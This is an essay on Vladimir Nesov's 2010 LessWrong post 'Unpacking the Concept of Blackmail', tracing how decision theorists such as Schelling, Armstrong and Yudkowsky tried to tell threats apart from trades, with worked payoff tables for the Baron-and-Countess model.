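# Vladimir Nesov's "Unpacking the Concept of 'Blackmail'" and the decision theory of threats

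## Blackmail in decision theory before December 2010

*Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* is a short post that Vladimir Nesov published on the discussion forum LessWrong on 10 December 2010. Nesov considers the familiar advice "don't respond to blackmail" and asks whether "blackmail" names a real feature of decision problems or only a class of situations that people habitually resist. Anyone who follows the advice must refuse threats but still accept trades, so they need a way to tell the two apart.

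In ordinary English, blackmail usually means a threat to reveal a secret. Writers on decision theory tend to use the word for any extortion by threat, and LessWrong's index page *Blackmail / Extortion* covers both under one heading. The broad usage is much older than the forum. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the text of a 1959 lecture, the strategic analyst Daniel Ellsberg (1968) treated both blackmail and deterrence as coercion. He modelled coercion as a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. Punishing normally harms the threatener too, so the victim can reasonably doubt that the threatener would do it.

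### Threats and commitment

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, had already explained how a threatener overcomes this doubt. Some threats only convey information. A firm that promises to cut its price if a competitor does may simply be describing what it would want to do anyway. Schelling was more interested in threats to do something the threatener has no wish to do, before the event or after it, such as ramming a car that fails to give way. This threatener wants to bind himself in advance. If the victim believes him, she gives in and he never has to carry out the threat. Schelling drew the odd-looking conclusion that the more certain the punishment for refusal, the less likely it is to happen. A threat also cannot be too large, as long as the victim still believes it.

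The binding is a commitment, a fixed and visible plan to act in a certain way even when doing so is against one's interest at the time. Schelling's example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for it, or forfeit $5,000. At any price above $16,000, the house would cost him more than $21,000, so he would walk away, and the seller can see this. Had the seller committed to $19,000 first, the buyer would have been the one who had to take it or leave it. If both commit by letter and the letters cross in the post, there is no sale.

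Victims can use the same device. A police officer who writes the licence number on a numbered, unerasable ticket before speaking to the driver makes the driver's threats useless, since the officer can no longer give way. But Schelling warned that obstinacy helps the victim only if it comes before the threatener commits.

The trouble with "never give in" arises when deterrence, the purpose of the rule, fails. As a policy, meaning a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it might observe, it looks excellent, because a blackmailer who knows that his target follows it gains nothing by threatening her. But if a committed blackmailer threatens her anyway, following the rule means accepting a large loss to avoid a small one.

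### Three theories of choice

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best causal consequences given its current situation. The victim of a committed blackmailer should therefore pay whenever paying is less bad for her than the punishment. By the same reasoning, she should have committed earlier to refusing, if she had thought of it and could have made the commitment visible.

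LessWrong's writers on decision theory were looking for alternatives to CDT, largely because of Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a reliable predictor, whom the forum calls Omega, puts $1,000 in one box. It puts $1 million in a second box only if it has predicted that the agent will take the second box alone. Omega has already filled the boxes when the agent chooses, so an agent who follows CDT takes both and gets $1,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, proposed timeless decision theory (TDT) instead. Under TDT, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. This includes Omega's prediction, so a TDT agent takes only the second box. Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent should follow the policy that is best from the standpoint it had before making any observations.

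What the word "updateless" adds is easiest to see in a problem of Nesov's own, from *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, which never lies, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100. On heads it would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if the agent was one who would hand over the $100 on tails. The coin has come up tails. Handing over the money now achieves nothing, and yet, judged from before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

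0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

while the policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent who had known about the game could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 for failing to pay. Nesov rules this out, because the agent first hears of the game after the toss, and he adds that it will never meet Omega again, so there is no reputation to protect. UDT pays. TDT in its original form does not naturally do so, since its agent takes the tails result as given before it starts to choose.

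A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* replied with "No-mega", a being that gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. Let p be the chance of meeting No-mega and 1 − p the chance of meeting Omega. The policy of paying is then worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only when p is below about 0.33. Even an updateless agent therefore needs some view about whom it is likely to meet.

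Refusing a blackmailer is much like paying Omega. The refuser loses in her actual situation and gains in others, where a blackmailer foresaw her refusal and left her alone. The comparison is imperfect because a blackmailer's choice of victim depends on who he expects to pay, while the result of a coin toss does not depend on who will pay.

### Ambient control

Nesov opens the blackmail post by asking readers to keep two of his earlier posts in mind. Both concern how a decision can influence things it does not cause. *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) starts from a version of Newcomb's problem that Vladimir Slepnev, another LessWrong writer, had written as a short computer program. The program takes no input, so its code alone fixes its output. The agent's task is still to make that output as large as possible, which makes sense because the agent's own code appears inside the program,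 once as the choice of boxes and once as Omega's prediction of the choice.

Nesov then alters the example. Omega now predicts with a different program, which always gives the same answer as the agent but need not resemble it in any other way. An agent that searched for copies of itself would find only the choice, and would wrongly conclude that the prediction lay outside its control. A decision problem, Nesov argues, should therefore not come with a ready-made list of what depends on the agent's decision. The agent has to work that out for itself, by proving statements of this kind:

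If the agent takes one box, the program outputs 1,000,000; if it takes both, the program outputs 1,000.

The agent then performs the act with the best proven result. Nesov uses the term "ambient control" for the way an agent's decision determines facts that depend logically on its decision procedure, including other agents' predictions of it. In *Ambient Decision Theory*, Nesov describes the resulting theory as a variant of UDT that uses first-order logic in place of Wei Dai's unspecified "mathematical intuition module".

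But the agent will perform only one of the two acts, so half of the proven statement concerns an act that never happens, and in logic a false premise implies anything. In *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*, published in October 2010, Nesov extends the idea from programs to anything with a fixed definition and shows how such false premises can mislead an agent. An agent that already knew it would choose act 2 could prove that act 1 yields 100,000, whatever act 1 really yields. It would then choose act 1 to get the 100,000, contradicting what it knew. The agent avoids this contradiction only because it cannot prove what it will do before it does it.

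The victim of a blackmailer has no such protection. By the time she has to decide, she knows that the outcome without a threat did not occur. The obvious definition of blackmail, which Nesov goes on to question, treats that outcome as the default and compares all others with it.

### The Baron and the Countess

Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* (LessWrong, March 2010) set out his understanding of a model of blackmail that Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. A Baron and a Countess have had an affair, and the Baron wants money to keep quiet. Exposure would reduce each one's utility by 100 units, and a payment would move 10 units from her to him. In each cell, the Baron's payoff comes first.

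| | Countess pays | Countess does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals the affair | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| Baron stays silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the Baron moves second and cannot commit himself. He then does better by staying silent, whether she has paid (10 rather than −90) or not (0 rather than −100). She can work this out, so she keeps her money and the affair stays secret.

Armstrong instead lets the Baron adopt a tactic, which is a response to each of the things the Countess might do. There are four.

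| Tactic | If she pays | If she does not pay | Her best reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | Reveal | Silent | Do not pay | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveal | Reveal | Do not pay | −100, −100 |
| Not-a-word | Silent | Silent | Do not pay | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | Silent | Reveal | Pay | 10, −10 |

The Baron has to predict a Countess who is predicting him, which could lead to an endless regress. Armstrong's Baron avoids this by assuming, for each tactic he considers, that she will see him as having that tactic and make her best reply. If he adopts blackmail, she will pay, because she would rather lose 10 than 100. No other tactic gives him more than 0, so he adopts blackmail. He could also threaten to burn down his own palace, and the outcome would be the same as long as she still believed him, because he never has to carry out the threat.

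All of this depends on the Baron choosing among conditional tactics while the Countess chooses only whether to pay, treating his tactic as a fixed fact that her decision cannot influence. Armstrong reports that Yudkowsky calls the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage", and argues that two agents cannot each hold it over the other. Omega holds it in Newcomb's problem, where the agent takes Omega's conditional rule as given and picks its boxes on that basis. The agent gains $1 million by accepting Omega's rule, whereas the Countess loses 10 by accepting the Baron's.

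Commenters on *The Blackmail Equation* immediately asked why the Countess could not have committed first, to never paying. Nothing in the payoffs rules this out. If the Baron has to take her refusal as fixed, revealing the affair gets him −100 and silence gets him 0, so he stays silent and she loses nothing. One commenter answered, much as Schelling would have, that whoever commits first wins. Another denied that "first" meant anything here, because an agent's source code already determines what it would do in every case. A Countess whose code would refuse therefore does not need to commit beforehand, provided that the Baron can learn what her code does. A commenter also cited the philosopher Derek Parfit, who on the commenter's reading favours ignoring threats when people's dispositions are transparent. Another objection was that Armstrong had assumed away the difficult part, since it is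 extremely hard to commit credibly to something one would rather not do.

Some Barons might threaten even a Countess known to refuse, and Armstrong's numbers allow a rough calculation of whether she should still refuse. Suppose that every Baron threatens a Countess who pays, and that a fraction q of Barons are stubborn, meaning that they also threaten a Countess who refuses, and carry out the threat. A Countess who always pays loses 10, and one who always refuses loses 100q on average, so refusing is better if fewer than one Baron in ten is stubborn. The commenter who first raised the question of commitment proposed that the Countess should pay only blackmailers whom her refusal would not have deterred, and only if nobody had deliberately made them that way. Without the last condition, a Baron could profit by making himself stubborn.

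Yudkowsky objected that Armstrong had overstated the result in an early version of the post, which said that the Countess could not plausibly raise herself out of the inferior position. According to Yudkowsky, the model showed only that a Countess "designed a particular way" is open to blackmail, and she might simply decide not to pay, whatever the Baron did. Armstrong agreed that his conditions were the ones that allow blackmail to succeed and revised the post, but he maintained that a Countess who genuinely treats the Baron's choice as fixed cannot also stop doing so. Yudkowsky's objection still holds, because the model assumes that she treats his choice as fixed, and the payoffs don't require her to.

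Yudkowsky thought the most likely resolution was "respond to offers, not to threats". One commenter noted that nobody yet had a decision algorithm that reliably did this. Another thought the rule could work among rational agents with full knowledge of one another but would be very hard to extend to cases of uncertainty. To follow the rule, an agent must already be able to tell an offer from a threat.

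A December 2010 LessWrong thread about a deleted post prompted Nesov's post. According to the Alignment Forum's *Roko's Basilisk*, the deleted post had tried to use TDT to argue against Yudkowsky's picture of an ideal AI. Nesov commented in the thread that the difficulty lay in the notion of blackmail, which he did not know how to distinguish formally from any other kind of bargaining. He then moved his discussion of that question from the comment into a separate post.

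## What Nesov's post argues

### The definition and the objection to it

Nesov begins *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* with the definition most people would give, which he then questions. It relies on a "default", roughly what happens if nobody does anything in particular. Harming someone means leaving them worse off than the default, and doing them good means leaving them better off. In blackmail, another agent's decision leaves you with two options, both worse for you than the default, and one of them better for the other agent. If the other agent had decided not to blackmail you, you would have had the default. In ordinary bargaining, the default is worse for you than the options the other agent presents.

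The Countess's situation fits this description. If the Baron makes no demand and keeps quiet, she gets 0. His threat makes her choose between losing 10 and losing 100, and he would much rather she lost 10.

The account of trade is slightly off, since turning down a normal offer returns you to the default, so the default is no worse than refusing. One commenter raised a larger problem. A state that threatens lawbreakers with prison seems to be blackmailing them, since building a prison and putting someone in it is surely not the default. The commenter did not want to conclude that people should ignore the law. The remaining option was to refuse all blackmail except from certain organisations, which the commenter found ugly, particularly because it was unclear which organisations should be exempt.

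Nesov's own objection is that the default can no longer happen once somebody has made a threat or an offer. He asks why it should then have any special standing, and how an agent could tell blackmail from trade by looking at the payoffs.

An example that is not Nesov's illustrates this point. Suppose the Countess is ill, and a Merchant offers her the only medicine for 10. Without it, she will lose 100. If he fails to sell it, he will be ruined, which is also a loss of 100. The table lists the visitor's payoff first and assumes that the Baron carries out his threat if the Countess refuses.

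| Visitor | She pays | She refuses | He never approaches her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron | 10, −10 | −100, −100 | 0, 0 |
| Merchant | 10, −10 | −100, −100 | −100, −100 |

The first two columns, which cover everything that can still happen when the Countess has to choose, are the same for the Baron and the Merchant. The two cases differ only in the last column, which describes an event that did not occur.

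She needs to treat the two men differently. If she treats the Merchant as she would a blackmailer, she gives up 90 to punish a man who came to sell her medicine. She would also be wrong to treat the Baron as a merchant, because she would then conclude that his silence is a service she should pay for. Nesov's example of this second mistake is regarding someone's not blowing up your car as a "charitable gift".

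### Blackmail as a verdict of intuition

Nesov hypothesises that the sense of being blackmailed is how it feels when the mind has concluded, by processes its owner does not understand, that it should not cooperate. This reverses the usual assumption that a person first recognises a demand as blackmail and then refuses it for that reason. He had already suggested that blackmail might be a category like rudeness or offence, a reaction that expresses disapproval and on balance protects the person who has it.

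If Nesov is right, "don't respond to blackmail" may be good advice, but it contains very little decision theory. The hard part is sorting demands into blackmail and trade. People do that by intuition, and following the rule only means acting on the result. A commenter suggested that the reason to refuse was to encourage others to bargain with you rather than blackmail you. Nesov replied that this did not explain what blackmail was, unless the commenter meant that calling a demand blackmail merely restates the decision to refuse it.

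The post's only evidence for the hypothesis is the trouble with the obvious definition, but a comment about price discrimination adds a little. The commenter wrote that nineteenth-century railway companies put deliberately uncomfortable benches in third-class carriages so that passengers would pay for second class. Software firms sell programs with restrictions that customers can pay to remove. Many people resent these practices, and the commenter wondered whether the resentment was related to blackmail. Under Nesov's first definition both are trade, because a passenger on a hard bench is still better off than one with no train. So people can feel something close to being blackmailed even when the definition classes the deal as trade.

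Another commenter asked what in the ancestral environment would have produced the intuition about blackmail, if it is built in. The commenter suspected that early humans had a very clear default, which was how a person would fare if nobody interacted with them, and an equally clear difference between stabbing someone and giving them fish. On this account, the default explains how the intuition arose, even if the intuition now responds to cases with no obvious default.

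The first part of Nesov's hypothesis does not establish the second. People may well classify demands by a process they cannot inspect, but what they are classifying may still have a simple definition. Someone who catches a ball cannot inspect the calculation either, but the ball's path is easy to describe. One commenter similarly objected that Nesov still had to explain why a decision algorithm would judge cooperation to be a mistake, and then check whether the cases where it does so form a distinctive class of problems.

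In a parenthesis, Nesov sketches one way to find such a class, though he says he does not see it clearly. It would start from some notion of resources, perhaps the amount of control an agent has, and distinguish spending them instrumentally, as a means to something else, from spending them terminally, on what the agent wants for its own sake. The default would be the course on which the agent spends less of its resources instrumentally. The Baron gives up 100 by revealing the affair and does not value the revelation itself, so revealing is instrumental and silence is the default. A commenter suggested a similar but simpler test, in which anything other than the default requires the other person to spend time, money or effort. By that test, leaving your car alone and not giving you food are both defaults.

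Another commenter raised a case that is a problem for both versions. A man who enjoys blowing up cars demands $10,000 to spare yours. He wants to blow it up for its own sake, so his spending on the bomb is terminal. Under the resource idea, the explosion would then seem to be the default and his offer to refrain a trade, but the commenter had no doubt that this was blackmail. Elsewhere in the thread, Nesov asked how anyone was supposed to measure effort.

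### The dispute over the impossible default

The commenter who gave the car-bomber example also suggested that the blackmailer's costs were ultimately opportunity costs, which have to be measured against some alternative. Nesov returned to his objection that once a threat has arrived, the default is just one more thing that did not happen. If it can still serve as the point of comparison, he asked, why not compare everything with a world in which the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody of a god, grants you $1,000?

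His critics thought the answer was obvious. The blackmailer could have chosen to leave you alone, but nobody could have chosen to summon the monster. A convincing commitment to refuse would have prevented the threat, whereas a convincing commitment to get $1,000 from the monster would not have made it exist.

Nesov wanted to know what this difference amounted to formally. He asked why, if a false premise implies anything, supposing that the blackmailer never got in touch doesn't imply that the Moon is made of cheese. A critic replied that this confuses two kinds of conditional. The critic's example was "If I did not post this comment, you are a pizza", which is true in the logician's sense because its first half is false. But it is false that Nesov would have been a pizza had the critic kept quiet. To assess the second kind, you work out what would follow from the smallest change to the world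 that would make the first half true. In the blackmail case, that could be a single alteration in the blackmailer's brain, which would not affect what the Moon is made of.

This is a reasonable account of how people use counterfactuals, and it distinguishes a blackmailer's restraint from a miracle. It also gives the default a workable meaning: whatever would have happened after the smallest change that stopped the blackmailer from making his demand. Nesov accepted that intuition works roughly like this. He was asking why an agent who cares about the actual world should let a world that is only similar to it affect her choice. The causal answer fails here because a commitment has to come before the threat.

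A later essay, *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, has a clearer example of the gap. Omega, here a nearly perfect predictor, threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless you pay $100. Making the threat leaves Omega slightly worse off, and it made the threat only because it predicted that you would pay. Almost everyone agrees that you should have committed beforehand to refusing. But if you never thought about the question until the threat arrived, the benefits of an earlier commitment don't determine what you should do now.

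The critics' method for constructing counterfactuals has the same problem. Nesov asked whether, when we imagine the victim acting differently, we should also change what other people think about her. A critic answered that we should, to the extent that her properties at the time caused those thoughts. But if she decides only now to refuse, her decision does not cause the blackmailer's earlier forecast. The method therefore leaves both his forecast and his threat in place, so refusing leaves her worse off than paying. CDT uses the same reasoning to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

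Some critics also pointed out that a blackmailer can back down at any time. One imagined a victim who refers the blackmailer to the police records of an earlier refusal, after which he takes his bomb to someone more likely to give in. To remove this "wiggle-room", Nesov stipulated that it is logically impossible for the blackmailer to refrain, but that the victim cannot prove this. He also stipulated that she has observed the blackmailer's decision to blackmail her and that causal negotiation is impossible.

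*Controlling Constant Programs* treats this assumption as the normal condition of anyone making a choice, although it looks contrived. If the blackmailer is a fixed program, his code determines whether he makes the threat, and the opposite outcome is inconsistent with that code. The options the victim won't choose are inconsistent in the same way, but she can still reason usefully about them because she normally can't prove which ones they are until she decides.

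An outcome can therefore matter to a decision even if it is impossible. Nesov later admitted in the thread that his questions had not been entirely straightforward, and said that the key was the difference between what is impossible and what the agent can prove impossible. This distinction refutes the critics' claim that refraining matters because it is logically possible, but it does not yet resolve the case of the monster, since an agent might be equally unable to prove that the monster will not pay.

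*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* also challenges the comparison with unchosen options. Every theory of choice has to consider acts that will not happen, but normally the agent could make any of them consistent by choosing it. A victim who refuses a perfect predictor must suppose that her choice makes her own situation impossible. According to the essay, she can make sense of this only by adopting some metaphysics. There might be other branches of reality in which her refusal spares her the threat, or her refusal might mean that this one never happened. She might also be an abstract computation that determines whether any threat occurs in the physical world. Wei Dai replied that his first post on UDT was quite explicit about its assumptions, since it described the decision-maker as a program that cares about what happens in other programs or mathematical structures.

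Nesov tries to assume less in *Controlling Constant Programs*. His agent values only the actual environment, and other worlds seem to have value only because of the form its proofs take. But to refuse on these grounds, the victim still cannot treat the threat she has received as settling which environment is actual.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has questioned whether the impossibility is needed. He was discussing functional decision theory, a successor to TDT developed by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which an agent considers an act by supposing something mathematically false about its own decision procedure. Schwarz asked why the agent shouldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". Some possible agents do choose A, so this supposition involves no contradiction. The Countess would then imagine being the kind of person who refuses. That makes the default legitimate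 again, but she still has to decide what to hold fixed. If she imagines a refuser who has already received the threat, she loses 100 by refusing, but if she imagines a refuser whom the Baron has yet to consider, she may well lose nothing.

### The "current guess"

Elsewhere in the comments on *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, Nesov offered a "current guess" that uses the second way of imagining the refuser. He proposed that in blackmail, the victim accepts a loss in her actual situation to make that situation less probable. The alternatives are better for her, so making them more probable raises her expected utility. Put more simply, you are facing blackmail when you wish that this were not happening and the correct action is the one that makes it as improbable as possible.

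Nesov contrasted blackmail with *Counterfactual Mugging*, where a coin fixes the probabilities of the two outcomes and the agent's loss in one improves the other. When a victim refuses a blackmailer, the refusal changes the probability of the other outcome but not its value.

The Countess's payoffs can illustrate the guess, though Nesov did not use them for this. Let p be the chance that a Baron threatens her if he knows she is a payer, and r the chance that he does so if he knows she is a refuser. She gets 0 if she is not threatened, and any Baron who threatens a refuser carries out the threat.

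| Policy | Chance of the bad situation | Payoff there | Payoff otherwise | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countess pays | p | −10 | 0 | −10p |
| Countess refuses | r | −100 | 0 | −100r |
| Agent pays Omega on tails | 0.5 | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Agent refuses Omega on tails | 0.5 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In the earlier calculation with stubborn Barons, every payer received a threat, so p was 1. In general, refusing is the better policy when 100r is less than 10p. If 60% of payers receive threats, a payer loses 6 on average. Refusing is then better if 3% of refusers receive threats, because a refuser loses 3 on average, but worse if 9% do, because the average loss is 9.

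The guess also gives a better answer to the question about the monster. The Countess's policy affects the probability that the Baron leaves her alone, but not the probability that a monster gives her $1,000. The critics had said something similar about commitments, but Nesov attaches the probability to the policy she is following, whether or not she committed to it in advance, so the answer still applies after the threat has arrived. The guess also gives the right result for the Merchant. If merchants stay away from a Countess known to refuse, her policy makes his visit less likely, but she wants him to visit.

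However, the guess makes "don't respond to blackmail" true by definition. When 3% of refusers receive threats, the Countess should refuse, so the Baron's demand is blackmail. When 9% do, she should pay, so the same demand is no longer blackmail on Nesov's wording. An agent has to work out the best policy before it can apply the word. That fits the post's hypothesis that the label describes the answer to a difficult problem, but it means an agent can't use the label to find the answer.

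Stuart Armstrong objected instead that the guess is too broad, because it also fits the blackmailer. If the Countess refuses, a committed Baron reveals the affair and loses 100, when he would have lost nothing by staying silent. He accepts that loss to make her less likely to refuse. Armstrong's own example was a nuclear blackmailer who commits to a war that would doom both sides, so that the other side is more likely to give in. He thought many ordinary negotiations would fit the guess as well.

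Nesov replied that Armstrong had left out part of the game. A blackmailer can also decide not to blackmail, whatever the victim would have done, so he controls both the utilities and the probabilities of the other outcomes. Even after his threat has failed, he can still consider the policy of never making it. Under Nesov's amended proposal, the victim must be able to change only the probabilities of the other outcomes, not their utilities. Nesov offered this as a guess at why people do not see a defied blackmailer as a victim of blackmail himself.

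The amendment works for the Countess only because, in the model, she has no choice to make when the Baron leaves her alone. If she could also break off the affair or confess it, she would control the utility of that outcome too, and the restriction would no longer identify her as the victim. Armstrong asked for a toy model of a case that was certainly blackmail under the definition. Nesov answered that simple blackmail was such a case, and that the problem seemed to arise in bigger games.

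## Attempts to separate threats from trades, 2010 to 2018

### Definitions from the 2010 thread

Armstrong posted his own definition in the comments on *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*. He proposed that a deal is blackmail if every option in it is worse for you than no deal, and if you can commit to a response that makes the deal unprofitable for the person proposing it. The Baron's threat qualifies because the Countess loses 10 or 100 instead of nothing, and the Baron also loses 100 if she refuses. The Merchant's offer does not qualify, because buying the medicine leaves her 90 better off than if he had made no offer.

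Armstrong pointed out that stubbornness can also help in a trade, since a sole buyer would do well to commit to rejecting anything less than 99% of the profit. But she wants the trade to happen, so she has to leave the seller something. A blackmail victim would rather have no deal, which lets her commit to a response that harms the blackmailer. Armstrong didn't mind if people called the absence of a deal the "default", but he thought the important point was that the victim preferred it.

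Nesov repeated his objection that being left alone is no longer one of the victim's options. He compared the victim to a customer who would rather have a free internet connection than pay any provider. A commenter replied that refusing to pay discourages blackmailers but doesn't give any provider a reason to offer the customer free service.

Armstrong's second condition excludes some cases that most people would call blackmail. In a 2013 LessWrong thread, a commenter imagined that a tabloid has offered the Baron $100,000 for the Countess's letters, and that he offers to sell them to her for $50,000 instead. Her refusal can't hurt him, because he can sell them to the tabloid for more. The commenter thought that this was still blackmail in ordinary usage, but that game theorists might want a narrower meaning. It makes no sense for the Countess to commit to refusing this offer, though it would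 if the Baron had to pay to publish the letters.

Another participant in the 2010 thread replaced "no deal" with a baseline that can be calculated. TheRULE applies to a two-player game with exactly one Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. The first player makes a credible threat, and the second, who has made no prior commitment, responds as well as she can. By this definition, he is being "too pushy" if he ends up better off than in the equilibrium and she ends up worse off.

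The commenter's example was a prisoner's dilemma in which the first player also has a bomb that kills everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If the bomb goes off, each loses 100. Both players defect in the only equilibrium. But the first player can threaten to use the bomb unless the second cooperates, and then defect himself. He gets 3 and she gets 0, so he is too pushy. If he had promised to cooperate if she did, both would have got 2, and neither would have had grounds for complaint.

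The Baron is also too pushy, because in the only equilibrium without a threat, he stays silent, she keeps her money, and both get 0.

This proposal is the most exact in the thread, and it gives the default a definite meaning wherever it applies. However, the commenter did not know how to extend it to games with several equilibria, such as bargaining games. This is a serious gap because, when two people haggle, almost any price that both prefer to no deal can be an equilibrium, so there is no single outcome to compare a demand with.

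A commenter also suggested asking what the other party would do if he did not think you responded to incentives. The Baron would keep quiet, since he would lose 100 and gain nothing by exposing the affair. The Merchant would have no reason to visit. The commenter applied this test to another case from the thread, in which a bystander will rescue a child drowning in a pond only for $1,000. This feels like blackmail, although the child drowns if the bystander does nothing. Under the test, it is blackmail if the bystander would have rescued the child had he thought you could not be influenced. The same demand from Clippy, LessWrong's imaginary AI that cares only about paperclips, would be a trade, because Clippy would have let the child drown.

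The commenter noticed that this gives people who bargain with you a reason to become cruel. If a man would enjoy hurting you anyway, his threat looks like an offer to refrain. You could disregard cruelty he adopted because he expected you to respond to incentives, but then you would need to know why he became cruel.

It is also unclear what someone who does not respond to incentives would do. One commenter pointed out that such a person might hand over $1,000 by default. In the 2013 thread, a commenter imagined a rock in the victim's place. Someone replied that defining the rock was much like defining the status quo, since one could build an automated rock that responds to threats by offering £10.

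Others took the drowning child as evidence that the default is a moral standard. One commenter wrote that demanding that her husband pay her to be faithful would be extortion, because she is supposed to be faithful. But if she really wanted a divorce, she could let him pay her for it. Another thought that people cry blackmail when somebody threatens to force them below an existing Schelling point, an outcome that people converge on without communicating because it stands out. When firefighters strike, both the union and city hall may feel blackmailed.

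### The letters and the MacGuffin

*Duller blackmail definitions* (Armstrong, 2013) gave two cases that a good definition of blackmail would have to separate. In both, one person commits to doing X unless a second person does Y. The first would not do X if he knew that the second would never do Y, and the second would prefer that the first had not made the commitment.

In the first case, he holds letters about an affair between them, and publication would hurt them both. X is publishing the letters and Y is paying him. In the second, he owns a MacGuffin, a film-maker's word for an object that the characters in a story want. He values it at £9 and the buyer at £1,000. X is rejecting any offer, and Y is offering more than £10. Turning down £9.50 is against his interest, just as publishing the letters is, so both cases fit the description. Armstrong added that if the owner had paid £500 for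 the MacGuffin, his behaviour would feel utterly reasonable, even though the £500 is already spent and doesn't change the formal structure.

The commenter Richard Kennaway asked why this was more than a decision about how to use a word. Armstrong replied that he wanted decision theories that resist blackmail but can still negotiate, which may be impossible if blackmail and negotiation do not differ.

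Kennaway thought they plainly did. A threat leaves its target worse off than if nobody had made it, whether she yields or refuses, while a buyer who turns down the MacGuffin is where she was before. Armstrong answered that the owner's commitment to reject low offers also leaves the buyer worse off than if he had not made it, so the difference seemed to be one of degree. He then gave examples with different stakes. A blackmailer might want only an evening's conversation in exchange for the letters. The MacGuffin might be the only thing that can save a civilisation, and its owner might refuse to sell it for less than 99.9% of the civilisation's worth.

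Armstrong had hoped to find a definition that did not need a disagreement point, bargaining theory's term for what each party gets if bargaining fails. He said that Kennaway was relying on one. Kennaway said that he was assuming nothing, since the situation before the negotiation was an objective fact. In his view, a blackmailer removes that situation as an option, while a shopkeeper leaves it available and adds another.

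Nesov objected that things may already be getting worse when a negotiation begins. If a landslide is closing on your uninsured country house, you will be worse off afterwards for reasons unrelated to the negotiation. He asked what distinguishes the landslide from the opponent's decision algorithm. If the Baron's character had already settled that he would threaten the Countess, his threat was on its way before he spoke, just like the landslide. Kennaway then needs a reason to count only the landslide as part of the status quo. Kennaway replied that he couldn't find the example the landslide came from.

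There is a reason. As with the monster, it is the effect of the victim's policy, which can keep the Baron away but cannot stop a landslide. The status quo has little to do with it. In a later discussion of extortion, a commenter drew the same contrast with rain, which falls whether or not people carry umbrellas.

Armstrong also doubted that people usually agree about the status quo, especially when they have dealt with each other for a long time. He accepted that a lot of law could be seen as specifying disagreement points, but he thought a legal system's choice need not follow from any deeper definition, and he cited the difficulty of intellectual property. Kennaway answered that the difficulty of writing exact rules did not imply a philosophical problem. Armstrong then pointed him to an example in which a manufacturer agrees to make a car for £100. The contract leaves out the colour because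 nobody expects green paint, which costs £150, when black paint costs £1. The manufacturer then commits to painting the car green, at a large loss, unless the customer pays £10 more. Kennaway did not find this difficult. He thought the manufacturer was breaking the contract, since both sides had reasonably presumed that the car would be black. Elsewhere, Armstrong admitted that he was having great trouble defining blackmail without a status quo. Kennaway asked why that was a problem, since people can still draw a border even though any border looks blurry from close enough. Armstrong replied that it was not necessarily a problem, but was an interesting result.

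Yudkowsky wanted a definition that would work in a world without commitments, which he did not think rational agents should need. He still counted the request for an evening's conversation as blackmail, because someone who would lose by publishing the letters would not threaten a person who ignored such threats. He treated the civilisation-saving MacGuffin as a different problem, that of dividing the gains from a trade, which he said nobody had yet solved. But he allowed that this problem and blackmail might turn out to be the same. A buyer could alter her own source code so that she never pays more than 10% of the value, and a seller who follows CDT would then sell at 10%. In both blackmail and trade, an agent could exploit followers of CDT by what he called "moving logically first".

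Armstrong was not convinced that removing commitments would help, because other options can play the same role. For example, a blackmailer could leave the letters with a servant who has orders to publish them. Armstrong had also seen no theory that separated blackmail from dividing the gains when each of two agents could have built objects that the other would value or dread.

### Dividing a surplus

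Another commenter, Oscar Cunningham, argued that both of Armstrong's cases are about dividing a surplus. The owner of the MacGuffin hands it over, and the buyer gives him £9 and puts £991 on the table. Both are now as well off as when they started, and they have £991 to divide. For the letters, suppose that publication would cost the holder £M and the other person £N. The holder destroys the letters and puts £M on the table, and the other person puts down £N. Each is now as badly off as if the letters had been published, but they have £(M + N) to divide.

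Cunningham thought the letters seem more like blackmail because their surplus has a natural Schelling point. If each person takes back what they put down, the result is the same as if the holder had destroyed the letters without asking for anything. By asking for money, the holder greedily demands more than that. An agent who always demands a fair share, as defined by the Schelling point, will therefore refuse the blackmailer but can still buy the MacGuffin.

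In the Countess's case, M and N are both 100, so there is 200 to divide. The Baron's demand would give him 110 and leave her 90. An even split gives the right answer here only because they have equal amounts at stake. If exposure would cost the Baron 20 and the Countess 100, an even split of the 120 would give each of them 60, and she would in effect be paying him 40 for his silence. To avoid this, she has to insist that each of them takes back their own money. The argument for that division is again that it matches the default, meaning what would have happened if he had never threatened her.

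Another commenter, wedrifid, suggested that calling something blackmail or extortion is how the decision to defect in an ultimatum game feels from the inside. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other can accept or defect by rejecting the split, which leaves both with nothing. A buyer who walks away from the MacGuffin because the owner wants £999 is defecting, and she may well call him an extortionist. Wedrifid described the definition as about two-thirds serious and acknowledged that some people comply with a demand even while calling it extortion. The definition also makes the line between blackmail and trade somewhat arbitrary. Wedrifid did not mean this as a criticism, and thought it was why established norms and obvious Schelling points are so valuable.

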